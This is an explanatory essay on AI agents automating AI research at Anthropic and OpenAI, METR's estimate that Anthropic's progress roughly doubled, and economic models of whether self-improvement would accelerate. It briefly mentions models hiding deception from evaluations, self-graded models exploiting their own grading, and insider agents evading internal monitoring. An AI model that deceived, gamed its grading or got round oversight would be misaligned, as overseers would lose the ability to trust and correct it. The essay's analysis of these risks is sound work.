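According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by phase of research. The agents were doing more in every phase than in January, especially technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

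| Step | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Very little | Set the priorities |
| Proposing ideas | Design experiments once they have a goal | Set the goal and the way to score it |
| Writing code | Most of it | Give directions and review the code |
| Running experiments | Start runs, watch them and repair many failures | Steer the longer tasks |
| Judging results | Analyse data and suggest next steps | Decide which results to trust and which ideas to pursue |
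| Deciding what to train | Little on their own | Decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model |

Agents are particularly good at fixing technical problems. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally have taken two to three days. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

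The quality of the code seems to have kept up with the quantity. Many, but not all, Anthropic staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact figure.

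### Agents against expert researchers

In late 2024, people were better than AI at research problems that took more than a working day. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours split across several attempts they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried ideas very quickly but gained little from extra time, while people came to understand the problem better.

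Agents have since become much better at this kind of problem. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic calls the newer model superhuman at this part of research. That is a fair description if the comparison is with a day of human work, though a person with a month might speed up the code by far more than 4 times.

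In April 2026, Anthropic let a team of agents design the experiments as well. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Researchers measured how much a method closes the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak supervisor closes half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using roughly $18,000 of computing.

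The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, but they were still cheap at $22.50 an hour. More seriously, their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) extended this approach to ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that agents can surpass specialists at fixing a fault that people can already define and measure, but defining the fault is often the difficult part of safety research. A method that lowers a small model's deception score may also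 fail on a larger model that is better at hiding deception.

Agents are much worse at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), also from August, tested models on 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Chance is 50%, and with 92 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it.

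People agree with the experts' labels only 77% of the time, so some pairs must be close calls, and a model could occasionally be right about which proposal would have worked when the experts are wrong. But a model with good judgement should still agree with experts on the easy pairs, and these models apparently did not do so reliably. The newer models did no better, even though almost every other measure of AI research ability has risen quickly.

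Anthropic has more encouraging evidence on smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

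Anthropic acknowledges that beating a researcher is much easier at moments selected because the researcher went wrong than on an ordinary day. The improvement is also only a little more than twice its standard error, if the two models' results are independent. Both findings could still be true, because the right next step in tracking down a crash usually becomes clear within hours, while it may take a year to find out whether a research proposal was good.

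Anthropic argues that models' poor judgement of research proposals may matter less than it seems. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. This is plausible, and it would explain how research could speed up while models' judgement remains poor. People would still be needed to choose among the growing number of experiments that agents can run.

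### "Leading" research and the research intern

Anthropic published its most quoted figure in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude was "leading" about 26% of the company's AI research and development. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. Its five levels are AI playing no part in a task, assisting, collaborating, leading, and working entirely without people. AI leads when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises.

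IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. To estimate this, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI involvement. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

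The 26% figure does not show that Claude sets the direction of a quarter of Anthropic's research, since people may have chosen every one of those tasks. Nor does it measure Claude's share of the company's progress, because one good decision about what to train can add more than a thousand routine repairs. Claude also rated its own contribution, and its ratings may be wrong about how much a person contributed in a meeting that left no written record. The same kind of bias would probably have affected the February figure, though, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably real.

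OpenAI's equivalent milestone is the "automated research intern", a goal it set in autumn 2025 and says it reached by September 2026. The company uses the term for an AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The intern still needs a good deal of supervision. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition, which requires human direction, but the intern is well short of a researcher who can solve a problem independently.

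OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the average is about 25 agent-hours per person per day, which is possible because many researchers run several agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In eight hours, an agent might do what takes a person a week, or it might spend most of the time on an approach that fails. The costs are a better sign that researchers find agents valuable. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

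As agents do more of the research, people can inspect a smaller share of their work. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further checks and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. These agents work inside the company that trains the next model, with access that an outside attacker would have to steal. If they were good enough for the staff to rely on, they could do harm there without being better researchers than the staff.

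### More output and faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. This does not make research eight times faster. If programming took up half of a researcher's week and AI reduced that time to nothing, the researcher would get through only twice as much work, because the other half would take as long as before. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

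Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless thinks the code figure is informative. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output, whichever standard economic model he used. He assumed that the code was as good as before, line for line, and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagreed with both his assumptions and his conclusion.

Staff give a higher estimate. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believed the true gain was somewhat lower but found the general picture plausible.

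Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if AI were as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having such employees without it. Redwood Research thinks such indifference is very unlikely. The survey asked only about output on projects that people would have been working on anyway, so staff could have answered honestly even if AI was less useful than a fourfold speedup in everything.

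Such estimates can be unreliable even when they are honest. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%.

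The slowdown in the first trial is now out of date. Those programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which could help with a piece of code but needed constant correction, and they already knew their projects better than any model did. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from the first trial who took part again were taking about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. The true saving was probably larger, because many participants had begun to withhold tasks from the study that they did not want to do without AI, which also suggests how much the tools had improved.

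The lesson that self-reports can be unreliable has held up better. When Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the results weak evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the models of the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based that conclusion on other evidence.

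### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made the most thorough outside assessment so far, and avoided relying on what Anthropic staff believed about their own productivity. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

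Its main measure was how fast Anthropic's models improve. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8).

The interval does not cover all of the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, for which METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress and mean that 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own models give the more reliable trend and 1.9 is the better estimate.

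METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the benchmarks are running out of questions that the best models get wrong. The gap between METR's time horizons and agents' success in real jobs suggests that performance on messier work may have improved less.

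METR then had to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now m times as fast as before, and AI supplies 80% of the extra, the pace without that contribution would be

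1 + 0.2 × (m − 1).

If the pace doubles from 1 to 2, AI supplies 80% of the increase, or 0.8, and the pace without that contribution is 1.2. The table applies the same 80% to METR's other figures.

| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Where the figure comes from | Pace without AI's share of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.06 |
| 1.4 | Index with all developers' models | 1.08 |
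| 1.9 | Index with Anthropic's models | 1.18 |
| 2.0 | METR's overall estimate | 1.20 |
| 3.0 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 1.40 |

By METR's overall estimate, AI progress is therefore about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would be without the recent gains from AI. The full effect of AI is somewhat larger, because researchers already had chatbots and early coding agents during the earlier period. This speedup is much less than the fourfold increase in output that staff reported in March, but both can be true, because staff can produce four times as much on their own projects while the company still waits for computing power, for long experiments to finish and for people to decide what to do with the results.

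METR also found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR there were "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, but it says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power) and details of what might hold progress back.

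That explanation is reasonable, since a description of how a company doubled its pace would be very useful to its rivals. But withholding the evidence makes it hard for readers to judge the 80% figure, which depends much more on interpretation than the 1.9 figure does. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it.

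METR's staff also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, but it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

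Even so, METR's figure deserves more weight than the companies' own. METR chose its own methods, published mixed results, and tried to measure progress directly instead of counting code or hours of agent time. The figure is not fully independent, because most of the data came from Anthropic. METR also found, without relying on Anthropic's records, that the length of tasks AI can do is doubling about twice as fast as it did before 2026, which supports an acceleration. But this finding covers the whole industry and cannot show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

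OpenAI reports similar changes in how researchers work, but its figures have had no comparable outside check. The company says progress will probably not keep up with its measures of agent use. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably since 2025, so the record was not due to agents alone.

### The early-warning threshold

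The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic made a doubling its own early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions, which come from the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July. Overall progress must have reached, or Anthropic must expect it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power.

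Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

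"Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a company can be improving its models twice as fast as before while the current ones still can't do the most important research alone.

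In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic already has. Her view fits METR's central estimate, but the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models would put Anthropic well short of the threshold. METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. The policy refers to the fastest rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR used a period that ran until October 2025, by which time Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code. If AI had already sped up progress during that period, Anthropic could have passed the policy's threshold before METR's measure reached two.

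## Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Better models could keep speeding up research, as Good expected, or progress could slow as the easiest gains run out.

### The gap in Good's argument

Good argued in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine was better than people at designing machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that it might not, because improvements may become harder to find or the process may have to wait for something else, such as computing power.

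Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. An intelligence explosion also requires each round of improvement to make the next one come sooner.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI improves AI systems, which are then better at making the next improvement. Using AI to improve software does not by itself create such a loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. That saves money, but it creates a loop only if the resulting models are better at finding the next saving.

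### What self-improving systems change

The term is often used more loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any AI system that helps modify itself, keeps the changes and continues to use the revised version. Many systems now do this, and they differ mainly in what they change.

| What changes | How it works | What limits the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, memory and tools | An agent rewrites its instructions or saves notes and skills for later tasks | The underlying model stays the same |
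| Code | An agent edits the program that runs it, and the versions that do well on tests survive | Improvements may suit only those tests |
| Training data | A model writes worked solutions, and the correct ones help to train the next version | Something has to identify the correct ones |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A model grades its own answers and further training reinforces the ones it graded highly | The model may learn to exploit its own grading |
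| Chips | AI helps to design faster hardware | Factories have to make it |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a well-known example of the second kind. It rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of alternative versions, any of which can become the starting point for later ones.

A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) illustrates this with AIDE², which repeatedly rewrites a research agent and keeps the rewrites that help. The research agent improved, but the program that rewrites it stayed fixed throughout the main experiment. To test whether a system is also getting better at making improvements, researchers could give its first and last versions the same agent to improve, with the same computing budget, and compare the results.

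In the broadest recent review, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. Existing studies do not establish that self-improvement can be unrestricted or reliably accelerate. Feedback quality is one of the main constraints. A July 2026 survey with the same main title reports that models can train themselves well only where answers are easy to check.

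These experiments are small compared with training a new model at a leading laboratory, so they are weak evidence about whether self-improvement at that scale would speed up. Most attempts to answer that question use economic models of research.

### When growth accelerates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduces the problem with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six, four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, and progress is fading. But if the second doubling takes three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is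 speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the first, the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of researchers.

The same reasoning fits into one equation. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research a fixed amount of hardware can do, and R the research input. Software then grows at the rate

g = c R^a A^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much additional research speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

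Once AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives

g ∝ A^(a − b)

so growth accelerates if a is greater than b, and fades if a is smaller. The ratio r = a/b is called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the dividing line is r = 1.

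If a = 1 and b = 0.7, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes 81% as long. If b = 1.3 instead, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| | b = 0.7 (r = 1.43) | b = 1 (r = 1) | b = 1.3 (r = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 5 doublings | 3.4 months | 5 months | 7.9 months |
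| Time for 10 doublings | 4.7 months | 10 months | 30 months |
| Time for 20 doublings | 5.2 months | 20 months | 23 years |

Taken literally, the figures in the first column would reach infinity after 5.3 months. Nobody expects that to happen, because r must fall as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Even in the last column, where progress fades, software would still double more than six times in the first year, an improvement of about 80-fold. But if the first doubling took six months, every figure in the table would be six times as large.

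### Estimates of r

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so researchers estimate r from past research done by people. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient while staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these figures gives r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

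In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) instead measured research effort by the number of published papers. The table shows their estimates alongside several others.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI, quoted by Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
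| Language models, from papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI efficiency, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| AI software in general | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Forethought's range is high partly because it includes a guessed allowance for two real sources of gains: improvements that make AI more capable rather than cheaper, and better ways of using a trained model.

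The data on research effort is poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that helped make today's language models possible. Counting only staff at AI companies leaves out university researchers. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at companies. If so, effort has grown less than the estimates assume, and the true r is higher.

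Measuring efficiency is harder still. Tadepalli averages four estimates of how quickly AI becomes more efficient. In the highest, AI becomes 3.2 times as efficient each year, and in the lowest it becomes 9% more efficient. With the same growth in staff, the highest estimate would give r = 1.4 and the lowest r = 0.1.

The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old models with and without particular innovations. These innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on the amount of computing power. If most software progress works only on ever larger computers, it may largely stop when the hardware stops growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year.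 With fixed hardware, they might have found different ones.

Tadepalli also separates two things that a single r combines. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of computing power can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. The returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

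In simulations that varied the uncertain figures, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The central estimate is so close to the threshold that a 6% or 7% reduction in efficiency returns would make self-improvement fade instead of speed up. The model also leaves out AI that judges research directions better than the best people do, and the possibility that experiments would run short of computing power.

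Cunningham and colleagues tested whether acceleration is already sustaining itself. In their model, this requires a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make research at least 15% more productive. They took the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. Staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure is likely even lower.

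However, the average may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would average 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Running short of computing power

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but the same computers as before, most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

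Economists often describe this kind of problem with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be AI labour and K the computing power available for experiments, both starting at 1 and with equal weights. Research input is then

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 2/(1/L + 1/K). If L and K both start at 1 and K stays fixed, ten times as much labour raises R from 1 to only 1.82, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. Higher elasticities give very different results.

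| Elasticity σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times the labour | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

In this model, any elasticity below 1 eventually stops an explosion unless b is negative. Once R can no longer rise, growth slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. A negative b would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

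Even when σ = 1 and there is no ceiling, the need for computing power lowers r because additional labour counts for less. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending at the leading laboratories. If so, r falls to a third of its value, which lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues for a high elasticity, most likely between 0.83 and 1. An elasticity of 0.5 would mean trillions of superintelligent researchers could only double the pace of progress. Forethought finds this implausible because such researchers could catch bugs before experiments start, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones. More efficient software also lets each experiment use less compute, so the number of experiments can grow even if the hardware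 does not. Estimates from manufacturing, such as 0.7, come from periods when the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands.

The last point is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing estimates, but it does not show that the true figure is higher. The argument about superintelligent researchers also depends partly on intuition, so someone who thinks large experiments are essential may find a low ceiling believable.

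Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They checked how far the companies shifted towards computing as it became cheaper relative to salaries. The result was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, and that these experiments became more expensive as the models grew. Under that assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

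Both results come from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption is a particularly serious problem for the second estimate because it makes the number of large experiments constant. The study is better evidence of how much the result depends on the need for large experiments than of whether self-improvement would speed up or fade.

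There is some evidence on both sides of whether self-improvement would require large experiments. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The number of near-frontier experiments that the world's computers could run also fell over the past decade, apparently without slowing progress in software. But innovations whose benefit depends on scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, which would be much more informative than further analysis of company accounts.

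Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining it as a gain in software worth at least 100,000 times more training compute, in less than a year and without new hardware. It considers a smaller acceleration more likely. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence when many of the inputs are guesses, which is a fair warning about most figures of this kind.

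### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the strong hypothesis that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks its defenders have not adequately supported the growth assumptions behind it. He considers prolonged exponential or faster growth an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

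He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. An online *Summary* of the paper gives his examples, drug development and agriculture, where returns on research spending have diminished rapidly. If each round of self-improvement made research 10% less productive, productivity would fall to 12% of its original level after 20 rounds.

The model of returns accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When b = 0.7, after ten doublings of software efficiency, the next takes 128 times as much research as the first. But software that is 1,024 times as efficient can run 1,024 times as many AI researchers, so they finish that doubling eight times as fast. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they outweigh the growth in research input. Computer hardware shows that returns can be high even in a field where progress keeps getting harder. Forethought cites estimates that the cost of computing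 has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though it thinks the estimates may be somewhat too high.

Thorstad's case is stronger on how far the growth would go. The estimates of r come from periods when research effort grew a few-fold a year, and they provide little evidence about what happens after the twentieth doubling. Efficiency is also different from intelligence. As Ho and Whitfill point out, unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have little effect on the world.

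*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical criticisms, defends the more modest hypothesis that there would be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. This hypothesis is much easier to support, and such a period may be enough to threaten human control. An 80-fold gain in a year could overwhelm the people overseeing AI even if progress then slowed.

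### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objected to the idea of intelligence acting alone. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which argues that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than itself, since none of the billions that have existed has done so. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his explanation that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in culture and other people, and that their environment currently holds people back.

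The observation about single brains is weak evidence about AI. AI laboratories copy, edit and run experiments on their models, which people cannot do with their own brains. An AI would also have the laboratory's code and records, thousands of copies of itself, and most of what people have written, so it would start with much of the civilisation that intelligence may depend on.

Chollet also argued that no intelligence is truly general, because no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online reply, points out that this matters only if all data is equally likely. The real world has regularities, and an AI only has to outperform people in that world.

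His most useful point is that large systems create obstacles to their own growth. As the number of scientists grows, for example, coordination gets harder and they duplicate one another's work more often. In the model of returns, this puts a below 1. If b = 0.7 and a = 0.6, r falls to 0.86 and improvement fades instead of accelerating. AI agents may waste less effort than people because they can share records instantly, but copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas.

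### Training time, verification and data

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers train large models in runs that can last for months. In the accelerating case, the tenth doubling would take less than five days, which no laboratory could achieve if every improvement required training a new model.

Forethought expects long training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. A laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a new model could use ten times as much effective computing power and still train in a third of the time. Agents could also improve prompts, tools and the software around a model without retraining it. Still, efficiency gains used to shorten training cannot also be used to improve models, so the delay could be substantial.

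Every self-improving system also has to identify which changes are improvements. The July survey found that models that grade themselves learn to exploit their own grading, and that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to check. Mistakes in judging changes can persist through many rounds because each version helps judge the next. Wen and colleagues therefore list independent validation as a central constraint. This validation takes time and often requires people.

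Cunningham and colleagues expect progress in spurts for a related reason. AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new model designs. If AI nearly eliminates one half of the cost of running a model, further progress depends on reducing the other half. A laboratory could see several months of accelerating progress and then a slowdown.

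Data may be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better selection of training text. Some of these gains, such as those from removing duplicate web pages, happen only once. AI can write new programming and mathematics exercises and check the answers, so data for those subjects should be easier to produce. AI has no equally quick way to find out whether a peace agreement will hold or how voters will respond to a new law.

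The loop could therefore accelerate in some skills and not in others. It only requires AI to keep getting better at AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. An agent could become far better than any person at programming and still bargain no better than a good diplomat. It might eventually discover a way to learn from much less data, which would help it catch up in other skills, but it would still need some experience of dealing with people.

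## Arguments that such agents will never be built

Some critics believe machines could never match human intelligence, in which case the speed of self-improvement would not matter. Others believe only that today's methods will fail, that success is many decades away, or that even very capable agents would have little power. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily weaken the others. If an AI proved a famous theorem, that would count against the view that no machine could, but it would have almost no bearing on whether a parliament would take orders from an AI.

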